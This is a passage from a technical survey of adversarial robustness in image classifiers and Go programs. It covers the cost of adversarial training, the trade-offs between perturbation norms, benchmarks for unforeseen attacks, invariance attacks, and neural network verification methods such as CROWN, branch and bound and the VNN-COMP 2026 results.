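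Recent work has instead looked for better training recipes, which the forecast does not cover. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal, in addition to the images it generates. It reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy with between zero and 50 million synthetic images. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) compares its method with earlier ones by fitting a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of training compute. These fits can show which method needs less compute within the measured range, but they cannot test the forecast, because a rising straight line has no plateau and eventually passes 100%.

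Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest a geometric reason for the slow progress. For each class, they started from random noise to sample images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence, then estimated how many independent directions these images vary in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with at most about 20 for natural images of a class. A set that fills almost the whole space of images passes close to nearly every image, so a small perturbation can reach it.

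Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where this number of dimensions was lower, but even in the most robust networks the number was far from the figure for natural images. This fits the view that current models are a long way from human perception. The correlation does not prove that the dimensions cause the fragility, and the fixed 90% confidence threshold might explain part of it. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident on images they classify correctly, so the threshold selects a more unusual set of images for them.

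### What adversarial training costs

Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that a training step with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss needs about nine times the computation of an ordinary one. An ordinary step takes the equivalent of three runs of the network, one to compute the output and about two to compute the gradient for the weights. The attack takes about 21 runs and the TRADES update another six, for a total of 27. Large synthetic datasets multiply the computation further.

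The loss of clean accuracy is harder to measure, because robust and ordinary models often differ in architecture and training data. *VanillaBench* compared RobustBench's 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average. The best robust models have become much more accurate since 2017, but the ten most robust still averaged 93.65% on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best standard model. That is about one error in 16 images, compared with one in 200.

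Even at this price, adversarial training provides no certificate for any input, so a better attack could still lower the 73.71% on RobustBench.

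## Why robustness to one attack does not carry over to others

A model that withstands one attack can fail against another in two ways. The new attack may search the same perturbation set S more thoroughly and find errors the first missed, as happened with Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Or it may use perturbations outside S. Even a proof that an ℓ∞ ball contains no adversarial examples does not rule out adversarial examples outside the ball.

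### How far a guarantee reaches in another norm

The standard budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, and neither of the balls they define contains the other. A perturbation at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, so its ℓ2 length is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attacker can instead change a single value by 0.5, which is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

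Robustness within one ball guarantees robustness within a ball of another kind only if the second ball fits inside the first. An ℓ2 ball fits inside the ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 only if its radius is at most 8/255, or 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by the full radius. An ℓ∞ ball fits inside the ℓ2 ball of 0.5 only if its corners do, which limits its budget to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. The table also includes the ℓ1 budget of 12 used earlier.

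| Robust up to | Guaranteed in ℓ∞ | Guaranteed in ℓ2 | Guaranteed in ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

Two linear models show how a model can withstand one attack and fail against the other. Both have a margin of 0.4 on some image. The first is the earlier linear model, which spreads its weights evenly over all 3,072 values. The second uses a single value with a weight of 1. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation at 8/255 lowers the first model's margin by 0.96, which changes its prediction, but lowers the second's by only 0.03. The worst ℓ2 perturbation at 0.5 lowers the first model's margin by only 0.28, but lowers the second's by 0.5, which changes its prediction, if the value can change by that much.

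The guaranteed radii are minimums. A network can be robust well beyond them, but only testing shows whether it is. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. Its accuracy was 57.3% under ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5, about 17 times the guaranteed radius, compared with 50.7% under the ℓ∞ attacks it was trained against. Under ℓ1 attacks of radius 12, however, its accuracy was only 16.0%.

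### A task on which no classifier resists both attacks

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, proves that for one simple task, no training method can produce a network that resists every kind of small perturbation.

In their task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least one half, and −y otherwise.
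- Each weak feature x₁ to x_d follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. The label barely affects any single weak feature, but their sum is informative.

With d = 3,072, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, η is 0.036. One classifier uses only the sign of x₀. The other uses the sign of the sum of the weak features. That sum has a mean of 111 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 55. The attacker has either an ℓ∞ budget of 2η (0.072) or an ℓ1 budget of 2.

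| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack, 0.072 | ℓ1 attack, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.5% |

Whether a feature is robust depends on the attack. The ℓ∞ attacker can't move x₀ past zero, but it can shift every weak feature by 2η, which moves their means from η to −η. The ℓ1 attacker can use its whole budget of 2 to change x₀ from 1 to −1, but the same budget can change the weak features' sum of 111 by at most 2.

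A cleverer classifier might combine both kinds of feature. The theorem rules this out: for these two budgets, the average of any classifier's error rates under the two attacks is at least 50%. The proof compares two attacked inputs:

1. The ℓ∞ attacker takes an input with label +1 and shifts every weak feature by −2η. The strong feature now looks like that of a +1 input and the weak features look like those of a −1 input. The right answer is still +1.
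2. The ℓ1 attacker takes an input with label −1 and flips its strong feature. This input also has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1, but the right answer is −1.

The two inputs have exactly the same probability distribution, so no classifier can tell which attacker produced them. If a classifier answers "+1" on 80% of them, it is right 80% of the time in the first case, where the true label is "+1", and 20% of the time in the second, where it is "-1". The same argument applies with the labels exchanged. The accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, which a program that always answers "+1" also achieves. Stronger attacks within the same budgets cannot raise that total.

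More training data or a larger network cannot help, because the theorem covers every possible classifier. It does depend on the budgets, because the strong feature alone would resist both attacks if the ℓ1 attacker had a budget below 1. Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to other pairs of dual norms. They also prove a slightly weaker version for rotations and shifts, which they model as moving the strong feature to one of N positions. The average error against an ℓ∞ attacker and a rotation-and-shift attacker is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

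The theorem does not show that photographs behave the same way. People recognise most photographs under small changes of either kind, so photographs probably contain features that resist both. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data. They suggest that current networks are fragile because they rely on superficial patterns that resemble the weak features. If so, experiments on networks should show a similar but less absolute trade-off.

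### The trade-off on digits and photographs

Tramèr and Boneh trained the same small network on MNIST digits in five ways. They trained three versions against attacks in a single norm each, a fourth on the average loss over all three attacks, and a fifth on whichever attack gave the highest loss for each digit. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test digits that each network classified correctly. The last column counts only digits that the network classified correctly under every attack.

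| Training | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ1, 10 | ℓ2, 2 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 only | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| Average of the three | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| Worst of the three | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Without a trade-off, one network could match the best specialist against each attack and keep up to 71.8% accuracy under all of them. The best result was 52.4%, even though many researchers regarded MNIST as nearly solved.

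The ℓ∞-trained network was both fragile outside its perturbation set and subject to gradient masking, which kept PGD from exposing the fragility. Under ℓ2 PGD it kept 78.1% accuracy, more than the 74.7% of the network trained against that attack, but the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 14.0%. Like Mądry and colleagues' digit network, it compares single pixels with a threshold in its first layer. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past the threshold. An ℓ2 attacker can, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD cannot use it to find which pixel to push. The networks trained on all three attacks learned similar thresholds, which partly explains their poor results.

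On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 7.8. The ℓ1-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but the ℓ∞-trained one kept only 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks. Training on the worse of the two attacks gave 61.1% accuracy under both, compared with a possible 66.2% without a trade-off. This five-point loss is far smaller than the theorem would suggest. Both jointly trained networks also reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so the trade-off appeared only on new images. More training data might therefore reduce it, although the experiment did not test this.

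### Accuracy on the union of several sets

A model's accuracy on each perturbation set separately may not determine its accuracy against an attacker who can choose among the sets. Suppose a model keeps 60% accuracy on each of two sets, so 40 of 100 images fail in each. If the same 40 images fail in both, the model keeps 60% against an attacker who can use either set. If the failures don't overlap, 80 images fail and it keeps 20%. In general, if the separate accuracies are a and b, the accuracy against this attacker can be anywhere from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b. With three sets at 60% each, it can be 0%.

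Union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in every set. In the CIFAR-10 experiment above, the network trained on the worse of two attacks had 65.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 62.5% under ℓ1 attacks. If the failures had been independent, union accuracy would have been about 41%. It was 61.1%, so the two attacks mostly fooled the network on the same images. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack. That pattern may not hold for other models or sets, so researchers have to measure union accuracy directly.

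Training on the worst of several attacks is, in principle, the right way to raise union accuracy. If each attack found the worst perturbation in its own set, the highest of their losses would be the true maximum over the union. In practice each attack is an imperfect search that ignores the other sets. Maini and colleagues therefore combine the sets within a single search, called multi steepest descent. At each step it works as follows:

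1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbation.
2. For each norm, take the steepest step in that norm and project the result into that norm's ball.
3. Measure the loss of each candidate, keep the one with the highest loss, and continue from there.

The search can start with a step that changes a few pixels strongly, then continue with one that changes all pixels slightly. The table shows their results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

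| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst of three attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average of three attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The ℓ∞-trained network has the highest ℓ∞ accuracy in the table but the lowest union accuracy. Compared with that network, training with multi steepest descent lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by less than three points and roughly triples union accuracy. Its union accuracy of 47.0% is close to its ℓ∞ accuracy of 48.0%, which means that the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks succeeded on hardly any images where the ℓ∞ attacks had failed.

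On MNIST, multi steepest descent reached 58.4% accuracy on the union, compared with 42.1% for training on the worst attack. Some of this gap may come from how Maini and colleagues reproduced the older method. It had scored 52.4% in Tramèr and Boneh's own tests, which used the same budgets but different attacks. But the new method was easier to tune. About 40% of its training runs exceeded 50% accuracy in a smaller test, while only 10% of the runs that used the worst attack exceeded 40%.

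### Attacks that combine perturbations

An attacker can also mix two kinds of perturbation in one image. In Tramèr and Boneh's affine attack, a share β of the budget goes to one kind and the remaining 1 − β to the other, for example half the usual rotation and half the usual ℓ∞ noise.

For a linear model, mixing two ℓp perturbations gains the attacker nothing over using the stronger one alone. If the full ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the margin by A and the full ℓ1 perturbation lowers it by B, a mixture that uses a fraction β of the ℓ∞ budget and 1 − β of the ℓ1 budget lowers it by at most βA + (1 − β)B, which is never more than the larger of A and B. Mixing also gained little against neural networks. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds of perturbation was 61.1% when the attacker could choose either kind for each input, and fell only to 58.0% when the attacker could mix them.

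Rotations and shifts move pixels instead of adding a perturbation to them, so the same argument does not apply. Mixing them with ℓ∞ noise reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, although the networks had trained on both.

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* that making the attacker split one budget between perturbations is artificial, because a slightly rotated photograph is as legitimate an input as the original. They let the attacker rotate and shift a CIFAR-10 image by the full amount and then add ℓ∞ noise with the full budget. A network trained with the TRADES loss on the union of the two perturbation sets kept 49.86% accuracy on that union but only 14.25% against the combination. Designers who test a model only against separate perturbations can miss a large share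 of its failures.

Training on combined perturbations worked better when single perturbations were mixed in. Against the combination, a network trained only on combinations kept 19.40% accuracy, while one that switched at random between ℓ∞ noise, rotations and combinations kept 35.33%. The second network also kept 49.17% on the union, with almost the same clean accuracy as the network trained on the union. These figures are upper bounds, because the attack first chose the rotation that did the most damage without noise, and a different rotation might do more damage once noise is added.

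### Attacks that nobody trained against

Training on a union works only for perturbations that the defender has thought of. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied how well robustness carries over to attacks that the defender did not train on. They used photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and 32 attacks, covering five types at six or seven budgets each. Three types were ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The fourth changed the frequency coefficients that JPEG uses to store an image, and the fifth, the elastic attack, warped the image by moving its contents smoothly over short distances.

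Training against strong elastic attacks raised accuracy against those attacks but lowered it against all four other types. Training against ℓ2 attacks gave slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks than ℓ∞ training did, but higher accuracy under all the other attacks. Kang and colleagues take this as some evidence that ℓ2 attacks are the better choice for training, even though ℓ∞ attacks are more popular.

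They stress that comparing defences at only one attack budget can mislead. If the elastic attack is so weak that it hardly affects any network, every defence seems to transfer to it, and if it is so strong that it defeats every network, no defence seems to. They therefore chose a range of budgets for each type of attack. At the smallest budget, a network trained against the attack is about as accurate as an ordinary network on clean images. At the largest, the attack substantially reduces even the trained network's accuracy or confuses people.

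A follow-up paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), turned the idea into a benchmark. Its score compares a network's accuracy with that of networks trained against the same attack, so that 100 means equally good. The score for unforeseen attacks is the average over six types, including simulated fog and snow. An ordinary network scored 14.0. Training against ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255 raised this to 42.3, but beyond a certain size, training against larger ℓ∞ attacks improved robustness to them and reduced robustness to the other types. At 32/255, the score against ℓ∞ attacks was 88.1, up from 72.1 at 4/255, while the score for unforeseen attacks had fallen to 31.8. The best network trained against ℓ2 attacks scored 50.7 on unforeseen attacks, though the benchmark may slightly favour ℓ2 training because one of the six types was an ℓ1 attack.

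The current version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) expands the collection to nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Each attack has its own settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes or the position of wood-grain rings laid over the photograph, and PGD searches for the worst settings within a limit. On ImageNet, the benchmark averages accuracy over eight of the attacks. The table includes two of these eight, JPEG and kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons. All figures are percentages.

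| Model | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training at 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 0.3 | 13.9 |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 8.1 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 46.2 | 27.7 |

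The three ResNet-50 rows give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. Adversarial training helps only a little against unforeseen attacks. DINOv2, a large model pretrained on a huge collection of images, has the highest average without any adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that robustness to unforeseen attacks is distinct from ℓp robustness, and that general progress in computer vision has at least partly improved it. Comparing the last two rows can't separate the effects of model size, training data and training method.

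ViT-base and DINOv2 also have very different weaknesses, which their averages do not show. ViT-base does well against JPEG and badly against kaleidoscope, and DINOv2 does the reverse. An attacker who could choose among the eight attacks would reduce both models' accuracy far below their averages, to at most 8.1% for ViT-base (its result on kaleidoscope) and at most 14.2% for DINOv2 (its result on snow).

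### Perturbation sets that are too large

Enlarging the budget to cover attacks outside S can make a model too robust if S grows to contain images of another class. An invariance attack changes what an image shows without changing the model's answer. For example, an attacker might turn a "3" into a "5" by redrawing a few pixels, and the model would still answer "3".

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such images from MNIST digits. For each digit, their program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it within the budget. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw an image gave it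 the same new label. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the program's changes succeeded on 37% of digits and the hand edits on 88%.

The most striking result concerns a model whose designers had proved that at least 87% of test digits keep their correct label under every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof, but matched the people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched people's labels only 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof was mathematically correct, but its assumption that no perturbation in S changes the class was false at this budget.

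Training for ℓp robustness made models agree less with people about when an image's label had changed. Among images perturbed with a budget of 0.3 that people gave a new label, an undefended network also gave the new label for 33%, and an adversarially trained network for none. These percentages come from a few dozen digits at most, but in a separate comparison of networks trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4, larger training budgets also led to less agreement with people.

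A smaller budget avoids the problem but gives up robustness to larger, harmless perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a goldfinch photograph. Replacing the bird with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 perturbation of size 19, and random noise of the same size is practically invisible. If a model's prediction stays the same under every perturbation of that size, it will still label the pineapple a goldfinch, but if it stays the same only under smaller ones, harmless noise may change it. No ε is right for both images, because the ℓ2 norm does not measure how much the content has changed.

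A network can learn to be too robust and still be accurate on the MNIST test set, because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and hardly any are ambiguous in the way that digits produced by an invariance attack are. A crude cue, such as the number of bright pixels, can help to identify an "8" in the dataset and survive large perturbations, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an "8". Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training set made such cues less useful and brought models' answers closer to people's, but models trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

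The labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that a perturbation limit of 8/255 may already be too large for some CIFAR-10 images. If people assign the perturbed images to another class, a network trained to keep the original labels would learn to ignore a real change in content.

The natural remedy is a perceptual distance, which is small when two images look alike to a person and large when they do not. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any new image without error by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example. An approximate perceptual distance might still be more useful than an ℓp norm, though if a neural network computed it, an attacker could target that network too. Kaufmann and colleagues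 also point out that earlier defences designed for unseen attacks were hard to compare, because each was evaluated on its own small selection of tests.

### Defended Go programs and new adversaries

In the board game Go, the attacker has no original input to stay close to and can make any legal move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) studies KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Researchers had earlier trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo, and it won by steering games into unusual positions where stones form a closed loop. KataGo's developers responded with a form of adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games against itself started from hand-written positions of this kind. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more variants.

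The resulting KataGo networks defended well against the original adversary. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the defended networks and beat the strongest one from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. One new adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move. That adversary used the same general type of loop that the training was supposed to cover. A human expert could also reproduce the attacks.

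The rules of Go had not changed, so the new adversaries searched the same perturbation set as before, but after the defence had dealt with the examples found so far. The defenders had trained on a tiny sample of losing positions compared with the number of possible games, and the networks did not generalise from it. A new adversary trained against the defended program was a much better test than the old adversary.

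## Proving that no perturbation works

Even if a newly trained adversary fails against a defended model, the next one may succeed. A verifier can rule this out, because it bounds the model's margin over every perturbation in S at once. It tries to show that

min over δ in S of the margin at x + δ > 0

With ten classes, the verifier can take the nine wrong classes one at a time and show that the correct class keeps a higher score than each.

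A verifier is sound if the model is robust whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it also finds either a proof or a counterexample in every case, where a counterexample is a perturbation in S that changes the model's answer. An incomplete verifier may instead answer "unknown", and one that always does so is sound but useless. Many verifiers start with an attack such as PGD, because finding a counterexample settles the case without a proof attempt.

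Brau and colleagues point out that a complete verifier can also measure how robust a prediction is. If a model is robust at 4/255 but not at 8/255, the next test is at 6/255, and each further test halves the remaining range.

### What NP-completeness rules out

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete verifiers.) A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, which here takes a single run of the network. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it quickly. A method that solved it quickly in every case would therefore solve all of those problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

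A logical formula, for example, can be translated into a network with one ReLU unit per clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" becomes the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A few more units reject inputs between 0 and 1. Finding an input that makes every clause unit output 0 then amounts to solving the formula.

The theorem makes it very unlikely that any sound and complete verifier is fast on every ReLU network. It doesn't rule out a verifier that is fast on the networks people use, or a fast incomplete one. Designers can also train networks to be easier to verify.

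In VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, several tools can solve every instance of some benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of 100 networks that encode logical formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them. Another benchmark comes from Katz and colleagues' tests on 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes each.

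However, these networks have only 300 ReLUs and five inputs. Brau and colleagues consider complete verification too slow for any network of interesting size that must respond in real time.

### Writing a ReLU as a yes-or-no choice

For a network of ReLUs and weighted sums, one can write the whole verification question as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums are already linear. Each ReLU, with input a and output z, needs one extra variable s, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

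z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u·s, z ≤ a − l·(1 − s)

Here l and u are known limits on a, with l < 0 < u. If s = 1, the second and fourth conditions force z to equal a. If s = 0, the first and third force z to equal 0. A standard solver can then find the exact worst margin.

A ReLU is stable if its input cannot change sign within S. It is then always on or always off, so it needs no extra variable. Unstable ReLUs cause the difficulty, because 50 of them allow up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of on and off.

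The bounds l and u only have to be valid, but tight ones make the problem much easier to solve. Gambella and colleagues make the same point about a similar constant in a mixed-integer version of regression.

### One network, three methods

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the model's answer is correct as long as z stays below 2.5, so that its margin is 2.5 − z.

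Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through each layer. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and z is at most 4. This bound is loose because no single input makes both sums equal 2. The first sum reaches 2 only at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the second is 0.

The triangle relaxation replaces each ReLU with the smallest convex region that contains its graph between l and u. The region has the lower edges z = 0 and z = a, and its upper edge is a straight line from the point where a = l and z = 0 to the point where a = z = u. The same triangle results from the mixed-integer encoding if s may take any value between 0 and 1. With limits of −2 and 2, the upper edge is a/2 + 1. Adding the upper edges of the two ReLUs gives

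z ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The terms in x₂ cancel. Intervals miss this because they treat the two sums as unrelated numbers.

Splitting on the signs of both sums gives four cases, and the network is linear in each:

- If both ReLUs are on, z = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If only the first is on, z = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- If only the second is on, z = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2.
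- If both are off, z = 0.

The true maximum is therefore 2.

| Method | Upper bound on z | Guaranteed margin | Proves that z stays below 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | −1.5 | No |
| Triangle relaxation | 3 | −0.5 | No |
| Splitting on both signs | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |

All three methods are sound, and the model is robust. The first two fail only because their bounds are loose.

### Linear bounds and branch and bound

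Solving a linear program with a triangle for every ReLU is slow on a large network. CROWN, a method from 2018, is faster because it uses only one straight line per ReLU at a time. To find an upper bound on an output, it works backwards from that output. It replaces each ReLU with a line above its graph if the ReLU's output has a positive weight, and with a line below its graph if the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the input, and the dual norm gives its maximum over an ℓp ball. In the example, this again yields x₁ + 2 and a bound of 3.

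In a deeper network, CROWN first needs the limits l and u for every hidden ReLU. It can compute them in the same way, layer by layer. Loose limits in one layer make the triangles in the next layer larger, so the errors can grow with depth.

The line below an unstable ReLU can have any slope α between 0 and 1, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. For example, ReLU(a) − a/2 equals |a|/2, so its minimum for a between −1 and 1 is 0. A slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.5, while a slope of 0.5 gives the exact minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so this search, unlike an attack, can stop at any point without affecting soundness.

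Branch and bound adds splitting, but only where the bounds are too loose. In the example, the first bound of 3 is not enough, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂:

1. If x₁ + x₂ is negative or zero, the first ReLU is off. The relaxation of the second gives z ≤ 2, which settles this case.
2. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the relaxation still gives only 3. The verifier splits again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂, and gets a bound of 2 in both new cases.

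The proof covers three final cases instead of four. In a large network, settling a case early can avoid a very large number of further splits, although the number of splits is still exponential in the worst case.

Each split also adds a condition that a bound over the whole input region would ignore. β-CROWN takes it into account through a multiplier β. Suppose both ReLUs are off and the verifier needs an upper bound on x₁. The input region alone gives 1. But both sums are now at most 0, so subtracting half of each cannot make the quantity smaller:

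x₁ ≤ x₁ − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 = 0

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, combines these methods and runs them on a GPU. For smaller networks, it also uses the mixed-integer encoding, with tight bounds from α-CROWN.

Some verifiers split the input region instead of the ReLUs. PyRAT, which came third, does this on small networks. Input splitting suits the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and halving the range of each one once would produce 2³⁰⁷² regions.

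The amount of splitting also depends on how a network is written. Suppose a stable ReLU outputs a value a between 0 and 2. Replacing it with 1 + ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(1 − a) never changes the result, but the network now has two unstable ReLUs. At a = 1, the triangle relaxation allows an output of 1.5, although the true output is 1. The VNN-COMP benchmark ReluSplitter makes old instances harder by destabilising stable ReLUs in a similar way. The two leading tools solved all 120 instances, while PyRAT solved 94.

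### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle is the smallest convex region for a single ReLU, so no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give a better bound than a linear program with a triangle for every ReLU. In the example that bound is 3, so no choice of slopes will prove that z stays below 2.5.

Hadi Salman and colleagues called this the convex relaxation barrier in 2019 and measured its effect. They used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the best possible relaxation exactly for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The results were not much better than the faster approximations, and a wide gap remained between what the verifiers could prove and what PGD could break. Most of the looseness therefore came from relaxing the ReLUs one at a time.

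Branching gets past the barrier because a ReLU whose sign is fixed needs no relaxation. Another way is to add constraints that involve several ReLUs at once. In the example, the absolute values of the two sums always add up to at most 2, because

|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| = 2 · max(|x₁|, |x₂|)

A ReLU's output is never larger than the absolute value of its input, so the sum of the two outputs is also at most 2. Adding this constraint gives the exact maximum without splitting. The triangles cannot express it, because it involves both ReLUs and each triangle covers only one.

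Useful constraints are hard to find because even 100 unstable ReLUs form 4,950 pairs and a far greater number of larger groups. α,β-CROWN uses such constraints, called cutting planes, and can derive some of them from the cases it has already examined.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit.

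The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, with settings chosen by each tool's developers. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an incorrect answer lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored zero. There was no bonus for speed. The best tool on each benchmark received a score of 100 and the others a proportional share, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

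| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (ninth place) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never branches. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The winner's better engineering probably explains part of the gap, but the result is consistent with the convex barrier, which SuperSimple cannot overcome.

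The winner settled 94% of all instances, but this figure overstates how easy verification is. Almost a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the networks had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the benchmark's designers left out images for which CROWN alone was enough. α,β-CROWN settled 160 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances.

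The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, VGG-16, is an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's ReLUs probably stay stable. On vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, where every pixel could change by 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties.

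### Networks trained for verification that still resist it

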